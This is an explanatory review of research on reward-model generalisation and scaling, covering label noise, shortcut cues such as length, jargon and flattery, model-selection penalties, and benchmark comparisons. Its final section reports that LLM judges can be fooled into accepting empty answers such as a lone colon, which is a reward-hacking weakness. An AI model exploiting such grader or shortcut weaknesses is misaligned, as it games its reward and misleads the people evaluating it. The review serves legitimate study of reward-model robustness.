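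Pukdee and colleagues first tested their theory on synthetic data with known scores. They increased the smallest margins without changing the order of the responses, and accuracy improved, especially with few comparisons. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. They then trained linear heads on frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four preference datasets. All four heads faced the same test prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model:

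| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The head trained on SHP had the smallest margins but beat the heads trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had much lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to a domain mismatch, because those two datasets emphasise safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and gave the best accuracy.

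This is suggestive, but with two explanatory measures and four datasets, many patterns would look consistent with the theory. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly smaller margins, yet its accuracy was no worse. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and how. Neither measure captures these differences, which could account for some of UltraFeedback's advantage. All four heads had the same number of parameters, so the experiment does not test whether connectivity can help choose a reward model's size. A developer could check this fairly easily for linear heads, because connectivity requires only the training comparisons and a sample of unlabelled prompts and responses from the setting where the model is used.

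## How a better fit can judge new prompts worse

A larger reward model may fit its training comparisons better because it has memorised wrong labels or learned a cue that tracks preference only in the training data. It may also have learned one of several rules that fit the training data equally well but give different results on other data. A complexity penalty can deal with memorised labels, but it does little about the other two problems and sometimes favours the wrong rule.

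### Memorised labels

Suppose annotators mislabel each pair at random with probability $\rho$. If people prefer A with probability $P$, annotators label A as preferred with probability $(1-\rho)P+\rho(1-P)$. With $\rho=0.3$, a 90% preference becomes 66%. As long as $\rho$ is below ½, the noisy probability stays on the same side of ½ as $P$, so a model that learned the noisy probabilities exactly would still order every pair correctly, but with less confidence. Random mistakes change the ordering only when a model fits them individually.

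Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training comparisons and measured how much of their original accuracy the reward models kept:

| Training data | OPT, 350M | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
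| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The 7B base model lost the most on three of the four datasets, which is what we would expect if larger models memorised more mistakes. But the chat version, which is the same size, lost only about as much as the small models, so there is no clear trend with size. The predicted probabilities moved towards ½ with more noise, as the formula implies.

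Extra parameters make it easier for a model to memorise mistakes, but a complexity penalty with a believable parameter count would catch this. Memorised mistakes raise the log loss on all new comparisons, including those from the training source, and AIC estimates the loss on those. Memorised mistakes therefore seldom explain why a model does better on familiar kinds of comparison and worse on unfamiliar ones. The exception is a model whose extra parameters matter mainly for prompts that are rare in training and common in use. Shimodaira's weighted penalty is meant for this case.

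Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, but annotators' real mistakes probably follow patterns. If hurried annotators tend to pick the longer response, for example, their mistakes don't average out, and the model learns to favour longer responses.

### A cue that stops working

In an invented example, two cues each point to one response in every comparison. A quality cue points to the preferred response 70% of the time, and a length cue does so 75% of the time. The two cues are independent given which response people prefer. A model that uses only quality gives it a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. A model that uses both cues keeps that weight and gives length a weight of $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$. Length has the larger weight, so the two-cue model follows it whenever the cues conflict.

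The developer has 1,000 comparisons and then uses the models on new prompts, where the length cue points to the preferred response only 40% of the time:

| | Quality only | Quality and length |
|---|---|---|
| Training log loss | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| AIC | 1,224 | 1,004 |
| BIC | 1,229 | 1,014 |
| Accuracy, same source | 70% | 75% |
| Accuracy, new prompts | 70% | 40% |
| Log loss, new prompts | 0.611 | 0.828 |

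Both criteria choose the two-cue model, which does worse than a coin flip on the new prompts. Adding the length weight improves the fit term by 221, so the penalty for one parameter would have to exceed 221 to reverse the choice. With 10,000 comparisons, the penalty would have to exceed 2,213, so more data from the same source makes the developer more certain of the wrong model.

AIC accurately estimates the loss on new comparisons from the training source. Fitting two weights to 1,000 comparisons makes the training loss about 0.002 nats too low as an estimate of that loss, and the penalty corrects for this. The change in the length cue adds another 0.328 nats to the loss on new prompts, and would add just as much with unlimited training data. Held-out comparisons from the training source would not reveal the problem either, since the two-cue model scores five points higher on them. *Spurious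 Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data come from the training distribution.

Weighting the comparisons by their inputs also fails. When quality favours A and length favours B, people prefer A 44% of the time in training and 78% of the time on the new prompts. The inputs are the same but the label probabilities differ, so this is not covariate shift. Pairs in which the two cues conflict make up 40% of the training data and 54% of the new data, so a developer who weights by the cues would count each conflicting pair 1.35 times and each agreeing pair 0.77 times. The estimated log loss on the new prompts is then 0.543 for the two-cue model and 0.654 for the quality model, so the developer still picks the two-cue model, and that model's weights are the same as before.

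People's underlying preferences may not have changed. Perhaps they always prefer the more informative response, but long responses were usually informative in training and are mostly padding on the new prompts. The labels would then depend on the full text in the same way as before, and only their relationship to the two cues would differ. Weights based on the full text could help if the training data contained enough padded responses. The two-cue model would learn a length weight of −0.41 and reach a log loss of 0.594 on the new prompts, better than the quality model's 0.611. The problem is therefore that the training data led the developer to the wrong weights, not that the model has too many cues.

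### Shortcuts in preference data

A shortcut is a cue, such as length, that a model relies on in place of what people value. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity, markers of confidence and template-like phrases as common shortcuts in reward models. The direction of a shortcut can vary between kinds of prompt. On mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models strongly favoured shorter answers, although people often associate reward models with favouring long ones.

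The same paper tested a shortcut directly by adding a spurious prefix to each test response with a probability of 0.3. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar data and 5.8 points on data from other sources.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. One rewrite about exercise, for example, replaced a plain remark on blood pressure with "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data, judged the same pairs.

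The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the formatting pairs. Annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time in a sample of training pairs where only one response contained it. The correlation between a feature and the preferred response, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models may amplify slight imbalances in their training data.

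These figures may overstate how much the models rely on the features. If jargon were an independent cue, a 54.4% imbalance would justify a weight of only 0.18. Even that weight decides the comparison when two responses are otherwise equal, and the measures count only which response wins. A reward model could therefore prefer the jargon in every rewritten pair while giving it a probability of 54%. Such a small weight would rarely matter when responses differ in substance. The main results are also averages over the four models, so they don't show whether larger models rely on the features more.

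Some superficial cues carry real information, so a developer can't remove every one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects content, since a more detailed answer is sometimes more helpful. A complexity penalty cannot separate the useful part of this correlation from the rest, because both improve the fit.

Some evidence suggests that more data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Shen and colleagues found that for most of their datasets, training on more of the comparisons did not improve results on most parts of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and sometimes made them worse. Reward models trained on 10,000 SafeRLHF comparisons beat ones trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shortcuts are only one possible reason, because the datasets also cover different topics.

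### When extra capacity strengthens a shortcut

In the invented example, the larger model fails because it can use the length cue. Extra capacity can also do harm when both models can use the same cues. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers on two datasets with a known shortcut in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender. Sagawa and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded each model's error on the group it classified worst.

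The Waterbirds experiment resembles widening a reward head on a frozen backbone. It put a logistic model on a fixed image network and varied the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 features. It was at least 42.4% for models with enough features to fit the training data perfectly. In CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks wide enough to reach zero training error. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

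Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model has to memorise. A small model can't memorise the rare images, and their extra weight means that getting them wrong adds a lot to the training loss, so it has to use a feature that works for every group. A large model can fit everything, and training tends to find the solution that needs the least memorising. In their simulation, the shortcut matches the label for 90% of 3,000 training points, which leaves 300 exceptions to memorise. The real feature is noisy, and even the best rule using it would misclassify about 16% of the points, or 476, so relying on the shortcut leaves fewer to memorise. When the groups were equally common, or when the shortcut feature contained only noise, large models did better than small ones on the worst group too.

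An accurate estimate of average loss would have favoured the large models here, because they had lower average error. AIC might have favoured a small model, but only because its penalty is based on the raw parameter count, which penalises every large model heavily whether or not it uses a shortcut.

These results depend on the extra weight given to rare groups. Without it, worst-group error was high at every model size. Developers usually train reward models on unweighted comparisons, so the results do not imply that a larger ordinary reward model will rely more on shortcuts. They do suggest that weighting the training data may fail to correct a large model.

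### Rules that fit equally well

Suppose the quality cue favours the longer response in every training comparison. A model that uses only quality and one that uses only length then make identical predictions on the training data. Each has one parameter, so they also have the same AIC and BIC. On new prompts where the two cues don't always favour the same response, one model could be right 70% of the time and the other 40%.

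When two rules fit the training comparisons equally well, a complexity penalty chooses the simpler one, which may well be the shortcut. A rule based on length needs only one feature, while a rule that judges quality could need 100. If both fit 1,000 comparisons equally well, the length rule scores better by 198 on AIC and by 684 on BIC.

Adding parameters can make the ambiguity worse because more rules then fit the training data. Likewise, in Pukdee and colleagues' theory, a more flexible model can never have higher connectivity. The rule a model learns depends partly on its starting point. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data their performance diverged, and pairs built on different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than pairs built on the same run.

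For example, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different amounts of data from different sources.

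They traced the difference to the underlying language models. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love", and the gap generally widened as either model got larger. Larger base models may therefore differ more before reward training on questions that the preference comparisons don't settle, but this evidence comes from one prompt and two model families.

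Reward models also differ in whose writing they prefer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly prefer text from their own base model, separately from the effect of their training data. Neither AIC nor BIC accounts for the base model's pretraining, so a developer cannot use either to decide which of these preferences is right for new prompts.

### Two designs of almost the same size

Parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, because reward models of nearly the same size can generalise very differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared ordinary, or explicit, reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimisation produces. An implicit reward model has no reward head and takes its score from the language model's own probabilities:

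$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same log loss. The two differ only in how they turn the backbone's output into a score.

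To see why this matters, consider one small training step on a single comparison, with the backbone frozen. For an explicit reward model, the score of some other response changes by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\,\langle h,\;h^{+}-h^{-}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, $h$ is the vector for the other response, and $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. The other response's score rises if its vector is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. These vectors tend to capture meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response should also rise.

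For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Different tokens in similar contexts can make a negative contribution, so raising the score of a chosen response can lower the score of its paraphrase. Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen training responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, accuracy stayed at 100% for the explicit models but fell to about 2% for the implicit ones.

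They then trained both kinds on realistic data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
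| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit and implicit reward models trained on maths were equally accurate on familiar data, but on another maths benchmark the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit ones were close to guessing. When trained on chat data, the explicit models were 10.6 points better than the implicit ones on familiar comparisons but 9.9 points worse on maths and code. Parameter counts cannot explain this reversal, because both tests used the same models.

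Lin and colleagues had found that explicit reward models did better than implicit ones in over 90% of their tests on other datasets, so the advantage evidently depends on how the new data differs from the training data. Token-level cues explain why implicit models do badly when the wording changes, but Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models did better when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code.

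They also ruled out the explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit models were right 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but could not produce a single correct route.

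### Better features from a larger backbone

A larger pretrained model may represent quality better, which would reduce a shortcut's influence on its choices. In the two-cue example, suppose this raises the quality cue's agreement with the labels from 70% to 80%. The weight on quality then rises from 0.85 to 1.39, which is more than the 1.10 on length. Quality now determines the choice when the cues conflict, and accuracy on the new prompts rises from 40% to 80%. If agreement rose only to 74%, length would still determine those choices and accuracy would stay at 40%. Real cues vary in strength from one comparison to the next, so accuracy would change more gradually.

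The length weight does not shrink in this example. The improved model is still overconfident on new prompts when both cues favour the same response, and its log loss there is 0.670, worse than the original quality-only model's 0.611. A larger backbone can therefore correct the ordering of responses but leave the probabilities badly wrong.

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found evidence for this mechanism in classifiers. They varied the depth and width of image networks and of BERT, a language model, using ordinary training without extra weight for rare groups. Larger pretrained models made fewer errors on the worst group in Waterbirds and in MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained network cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Size made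 little difference on the two CelebA tasks. It also made little difference for networks trained from scratch, which suggests the benefit comes from what a larger network learns in pretraining.

This doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who used extra weights and, on Waterbirds, added features to a fixed network without improving the network itself. Larger models may also still rely on shortcuts. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained models improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but that the gap between the two did not change. A larger backbone could improve a reward model's accuracy in the same way, while a wider head on the same backbone can only recombine the backbone's existing features.

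## Accuracy on new prompts as reward models grow

Larger reward models usually predict preferences better on both familiar and new data. Some papers report that a smaller model did better, or suggest that a larger one overfitted, but most of these cases have other explanations. A case counts as a reversal only if the larger of two reward models does better on comparisons from the training source and worse on comparisons from elsewhere. The two models must also belong to the same family and be trained on the same data, because otherwise the difference could come from the backbone's pretraining or from the labels.

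Small differences can also arise by chance. If two models disagree about 10% of 4,000 test comparisons, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.1/4{,}000}$, or 0.5 percentage points. A gap of less than one point on such a test could easily be luck. Retraining either model with a different random seed would add variation.

### Early results at OpenAI

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1.

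They also tested two of the models on summaries of news articles, the same change of source that Lin and colleagues later used. The model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the labellers 62.4% of the time and the one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. The larger model is about 2.4 doublings bigger, so accuracy on news rose by about 1.7 points per doubling. The gain on Reddit posts was almost the same, which suggests that the larger models had learned something about summaries in general.

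The benefit was much smaller for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found that doubling the size of its reward model raised accuracy by roughly 0.4 points, though the trend was noisy. At that rate, making the reward model eight times as large would add about 1.2 points of accuracy, compared with 5.4 at the rate for summaries.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the assistant had 175 billion. OpenAI reported that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but it chose the smaller size because training the larger ones was less stable and using them required far more computing power. The choice is therefore not evidence that large reward models are less accurate on new prompts, although it is sometimes taken as evidence against them.

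### Video reward models with 1 to 14 billion parameters

The most explicit suggestion that a larger reward model overfitted comes from *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which built reward models for generated video on InternVL3, a family of vision-language models. The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of models with 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters for three epochs each. Annotators had marked single videos as pass or fail, and the researchers created comparisons by pairing videos that passed with videos that failed.

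The study assessed visual quality and text alignment separately. Visual quality covered whether the motion obeyed physical laws and whether people and objects kept their proper shape, while text alignment was whether the video matched its prompt. The familiar test used held-out videos from the training source, and the new one used videos from other generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance. The new test mainly changed the responses, although its videos also came from their own set of prompts.

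| Judgment and size | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Margin, familiar | Margin, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, 1B | 76.25% | 77.65% | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| Visual quality, 8B | 78.48% | 81.43% | 3.60 | 5.51 |
| Visual quality, 14B | 78.57% | 81.71% | 3.69 | 5.19 |
| Text alignment, 1B | 77.48% | 58.45% | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| Text alignment, 8B | 79.02% | 63.46% | 2.11 | 0.92 |
| Text alignment, 14B | 78.83% | 65.29% | 2.15 | 0.71 |

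The margin is how much higher the better video scores than the worse one, on average. When the model grew from 8 to 14 billion parameters, the margin on new videos fell for both visual quality and text alignment. Lian and colleagues take this as a sign that the 14B model may be overfitting. But accuracy on new videos rose by 0.28 points for visual quality and 1.83 points for text alignment. For text alignment, accuracy on familiar videos fell slightly, which is the opposite of a model improving on familiar videos while getting worse on new ones. The gap between text-alignment accuracy on familiar and new videos also shrank as the model grew, from 19.0 points to 15.6 and then 13.5.

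A smaller margin can be an improvement. Suppose a model separates every pair by the same gap $g$ and orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly. Its average margin is then $(2a-1)g$. For visual quality on new videos, solving for $g$ gives a gap of about 8.8 for the 8B model and 8.2 for the 14B model. A gap of 8.8 means 99.98% confidence, but a model that is right 81% of the time should have a gap of about 1.5. Under this simplification, the log loss is 1.63 for the 8B model and 1.50 for the 14B model, so the model with the smaller margin predicts better.

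Real gaps vary between pairs and are probably smaller on pairs the model gets wrong, so the true losses should be lower than these. The training settings also include a reward margin of 3.0, which may have been intended to spread the scores out. Still, the example shows that accuracy and log loss can both improve while the margin falls. Log loss on the new videos would test overfitting more directly.

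The 0.28-point gain in visual quality is also fragile, because it depends on which layers of the backbone the reward head combines. Lian and colleagues report three other choices of layers for the 14B model, and all three gave lower accuracy on new videos (80.31% to 81.16%) than the 8B model's 81.43%. With one of these choices, the 14B model scored 78.50% on familiar videos, 0.02 points better than the 8B model, and 80.31% on new ones, 1.12 points worse, which technically meets the definition of a reversal.

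This is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.02 points in accuracy on familiar videos is surely noise. The 8B model's accuracy on new videos is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the main model has the same 78.48% accuracy on familiar videos but only 80.08% on new ones. If that is the right baseline, all four versions of the 14B model do better than the 8B model on new videos. The sensible reading is that accuracy on visual quality levelled off between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

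The design of the reward head made a much bigger difference. In one test of visual quality, a linear head that read the backbone's last token was right on 74.69% of familiar comparisons and 78.66% of new ones. A linear head that read a special token added to the input scored 75.91% and 73.61%, so it was 1.2 points better on familiar videos and about 5 points worse on new ones. This reversal is larger than any that Lian and colleagues found between model sizes, even though the two heads should differ very little in parameter count.

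### Image reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for generated images, starting from vision-language models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model is given a prompt and two images and asked whether one image is better than the other. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", rather than the output of a separate reward head.

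The familiar test had 2,500 held-out comparisons from the training data, and the new one had over 4,000 comparisons from two public datasets.

| Parameters | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 64.70% | 69.10% |
| 2B | 69.36% | 69.59% |
| 4B | 65.37% | 71.92% |
| 8B | 74.92% | 71.94% |
| 26B | 78.44% | 80.90% |

Accuracy on new images never falls as size increases, so none of the ten pairs of models is a reversal. From 2 to 4 billion parameters, accuracy on familiar images falls by 4.0 points while accuracy on new images rises by 2.3. A developer who chose between these two models by held-out accuracy on familiar images would have picked the 2-billion-parameter model, which did worse on new images.

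Accuracy on familiar images is also a poor guide to how much accuracy on new images will improve at the next model size. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on familiar images rose by 9.6 points, but accuracy on new images rose by only 0.02. From 8 to 26 billion, accuracy on familiar images rose by 3.5 points and accuracy on new images by 9.0. Someone whose largest model had 8 billion parameters could easily have concluded that accuracy on new images had stopped improving.

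Part of this irregularity may come from the backbones. Wu and colleagues used the InternVL architecture at every size, but InternVL releases in this range use language models from different families, so the 2B and 4B models may differ in pretraining as well as in size. The 4-point drop on the familiar test is unlikely to come from the choice of test pairs, since the test has 2,500 comparisons, but it could reflect an unlucky training run.

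The new images were easier than the familiar ones for every model except the 8B. Accuracy on new data minus accuracy on familiar data therefore depends partly on how hard each test is, so it cannot measure generalisation by itself. Comparing two models on the same test avoids this problem.

### When a 7B or 8B model beats a 20B or 27B model

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) remark in *RM-R1* that smaller reward models sometimes outperform larger ones. Their examples are two InternLM2 models, with 7 and 20 billion parameters, and two Skywork models, with 8 and 27 billion, all using a conventional reward head. They compared the models on three benchmarks: RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning; RM-Bench, which tests whether models notice subtle errors and avoid being swayed by superficial style; and RMB, which covers 49 kinds of realistic task.

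| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1, 8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Skywork on Gemma 2, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 73.8 |

The larger InternLM2 model scored 2.6 points higher on RewardBench and 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench. Its average is lower only because it scored 4.2 points lower on RMB. The difference in averages is tiny, and it shrinks to 0.1 points after correcting the larger model's reported average of 73.6 to 73.8, the mean of its three scores.

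The result on RMB could still be part of a reversal, since a model that learned more from its training data might do worse on tasks the data did not cover. But none of the three benchmarks is a held-out sample of the InternLM2 training comparisons, so these figures cannot show which model fitted those comparisons better. It would help to know both models' accuracy on comparisons held out from training, and which of the 49 kinds of task account for the drop.

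The drop is bigger for the Skywork models. The larger model scored 9.1 points lower than the smaller one on RMB and 2.8 points lower on RM-Bench, but 1.3 points higher on RewardBench. These two models also have different backbones, Meta's Llama 3.1 for the smaller and Google's Gemma 2 for the larger. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on these two families inherit different preferences, so the drop may have more to do with Gemma than with the larger model's 27 billion parameters. Separating the two explanations would require training a smaller Gemma 2 model, or a larger Llama 3.1 model, on the same comparisons.

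Comparisons between developers are even harder to interpret. On the same three benchmarks, Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model averaged 77.1, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM had the best average among conventional models, at 78.8, while SteerLM, also with 70 billion parameters, scored only 66.5. These models differ in data, backbone, training method and release date, so their ranking doesn't show the effect of size alone.

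### Text reward models trained at several sizes

Chen and colleagues also trained their own models, at three sizes, to write out reasons before choosing a response. For an open-ended request, the model writes criteria and then judges both responses against them. For a mathematics or coding question, it first solves the problem itself. The researchers trained the models to imitate reasoning from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices.

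With Qwen 2.5 backbones, accuracy rose at each step from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters on all three benchmarks, rising overall from 85.2 to 91.4 on RewardBench, from 70.2 to 79.1 on RM-Bench and from 66.4 to 73.0 on RMB. A second series, built on models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, also improved at every step on every benchmark. Training helped the larger models more, even relative to their higher starting accuracy.

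These results do not show that the InternLM2 or Skywork models would also have improved with the same backbone and data. A model that solves the problem first can use abilities that a single linear layer may be unable to extract from the backbone's final vector. Chen and colleagues found that allowing more tokens for reasoning also improved accuracy, so larger models could be more accurate partly because they use those tokens better.

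In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare models that differ in fewer ways besides size. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 14,000 examples, drawn from many public datasets. Each example included a written rubric and an explanation of the correct judgment, which could be a comparison, a score from 1 to 5, or a yes-or-no verdict.

| Test | 4B | 8B | 14B |
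|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, accuracy | 80.6% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| RewardBench, accuracy | 87.5% | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| FeedbackBench, rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| News summaries, faithfulness | 66.7% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| News summaries, coherence (rank correlation) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The summary tests come from XSUM, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. A summary is faithful if it claims nothing the article doesn't support. As the reward model grew from 4 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on faithfulness fell by 0.9 points, while most other results improved. Accuracy on coherence then fell from 8 to 14 billion.

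FeedbackBench is probably the closest of these to a familiar test, because the training data included examples from the same project. If we treat it as the familiar test and faithfulness as the only new one, the step from 4B to 8B fits the definition of a reversal. But Anugraha and colleagues report eight measures for each size, and only one falls at each of the two steps. Two small declines among 16 changes are not surprising.

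Before fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3 models were less accurate on faithfulness, with the 4B model scoring 75.9%, the 8B 72.5% and the 14B 70.2%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy at every size, but the larger models lost less (9.2, 6.7 and 1.7 points respectively), and the 14B ended up the most accurate. If larger models had overfitted the training examples more, we might have expected them to lose more.

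*WorldPM* (2025) covers a wider range of reward model sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 million comparisons from public forums. Accuracy at identifying responses with deliberately deceptive features rose steadily with model size, and gains on questions with objective answers appeared mainly in the larger models. But on tests of subjective preference, where the labels come from a small number of people or AI judges, accuracy showed no consistent trend with size.

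This plateau is on one kind of test and does not necessarily mean that the larger models learned less. Judges who have unusual tastes or often disagree with each other limit accuracy for reward models of every size.

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the data curation project, produced eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Within each backbone family, average benchmark accuracy rose with size. That fits the general trend, although an average can hide a decline on a single benchmark, as it does for InternLM2.

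### Judging the same response under different prompts

Most of these tests require a reward model to pick the better of two responses overall, which it can often do correctly without relying much on the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that prevents this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as terse and technical or chatty and detailed. Language models then wrote a separate prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four.

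One task is to define armed robbery. A short, formal definition suits someone preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Both responses can be good, so the reward model's ranking of them has to depend on the prompt.

A model that ignores the prompt scores exactly 50%, because whichever of two responses it prefers will be right for one prompt and wrong for the other. The best reward model in the benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, scored 69.97%. It picked the right response out of all four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that ignores the prompt.

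All the conventional reward models that Zhou and Li tested on the benchmark had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with size for such models. Five of these models share the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, yet their accuracy ranges from 62.7% to 68.0%. That 5.3-point spread is about as large as the gain from three doublings of size in the work on Reddit summaries. Better training data or a better training method may therefore help as much as making the model eight times larger.

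Zhou and Li also tested much larger language models that had no reward training and were only instructed to judge responses. Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, scored 69.77% when it ranked all four responses at once. The best small model of this kind, with 7 billion parameters, scored 66.81%, so Zhou and Li conclude that the gain from a larger model is limited.

That comparison changes the scoring method as well as the size. The 7-billion-parameter model judged each response separately rather than ranking them, and its score was the probability that it would call the response good. With the same ranking method, accuracy rose from 57.84% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 69.77% for the largest one, a gain of 11.9 percentage points. When the models gave each response a mark out of 10, the gain was 13.1 percentage points. Size helped a lot within each method, but the method that worked best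 for small models was not tested on large ones.

Large models were still unreliable when prompts were reworded. The researchers rephrased each prompt twice without changing its meaning and checked whether the ranking of all four responses stayed the same. The largest Qwen3 model kept the same ranking only 16.3% of the time when it ranked the responses directly, compared with 58.0% for the *Skywork-Reward-V2* model. Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the wording of the prompt.

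### Larger judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that errors did not fall steadily with size among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to check answers against a reference solution, but the answers they received had no content, such as a single colon or a phrase that only introduces a solution.

The smallest model accepted few of these empty answers but was also poor at judging real ones. Acceptance of empty answers rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models with 7 and 14 billion best balanced rejecting empty answers with judging real ones correctly, and acceptance of empty answers rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers suggest that the largest models may solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the submitted answer.

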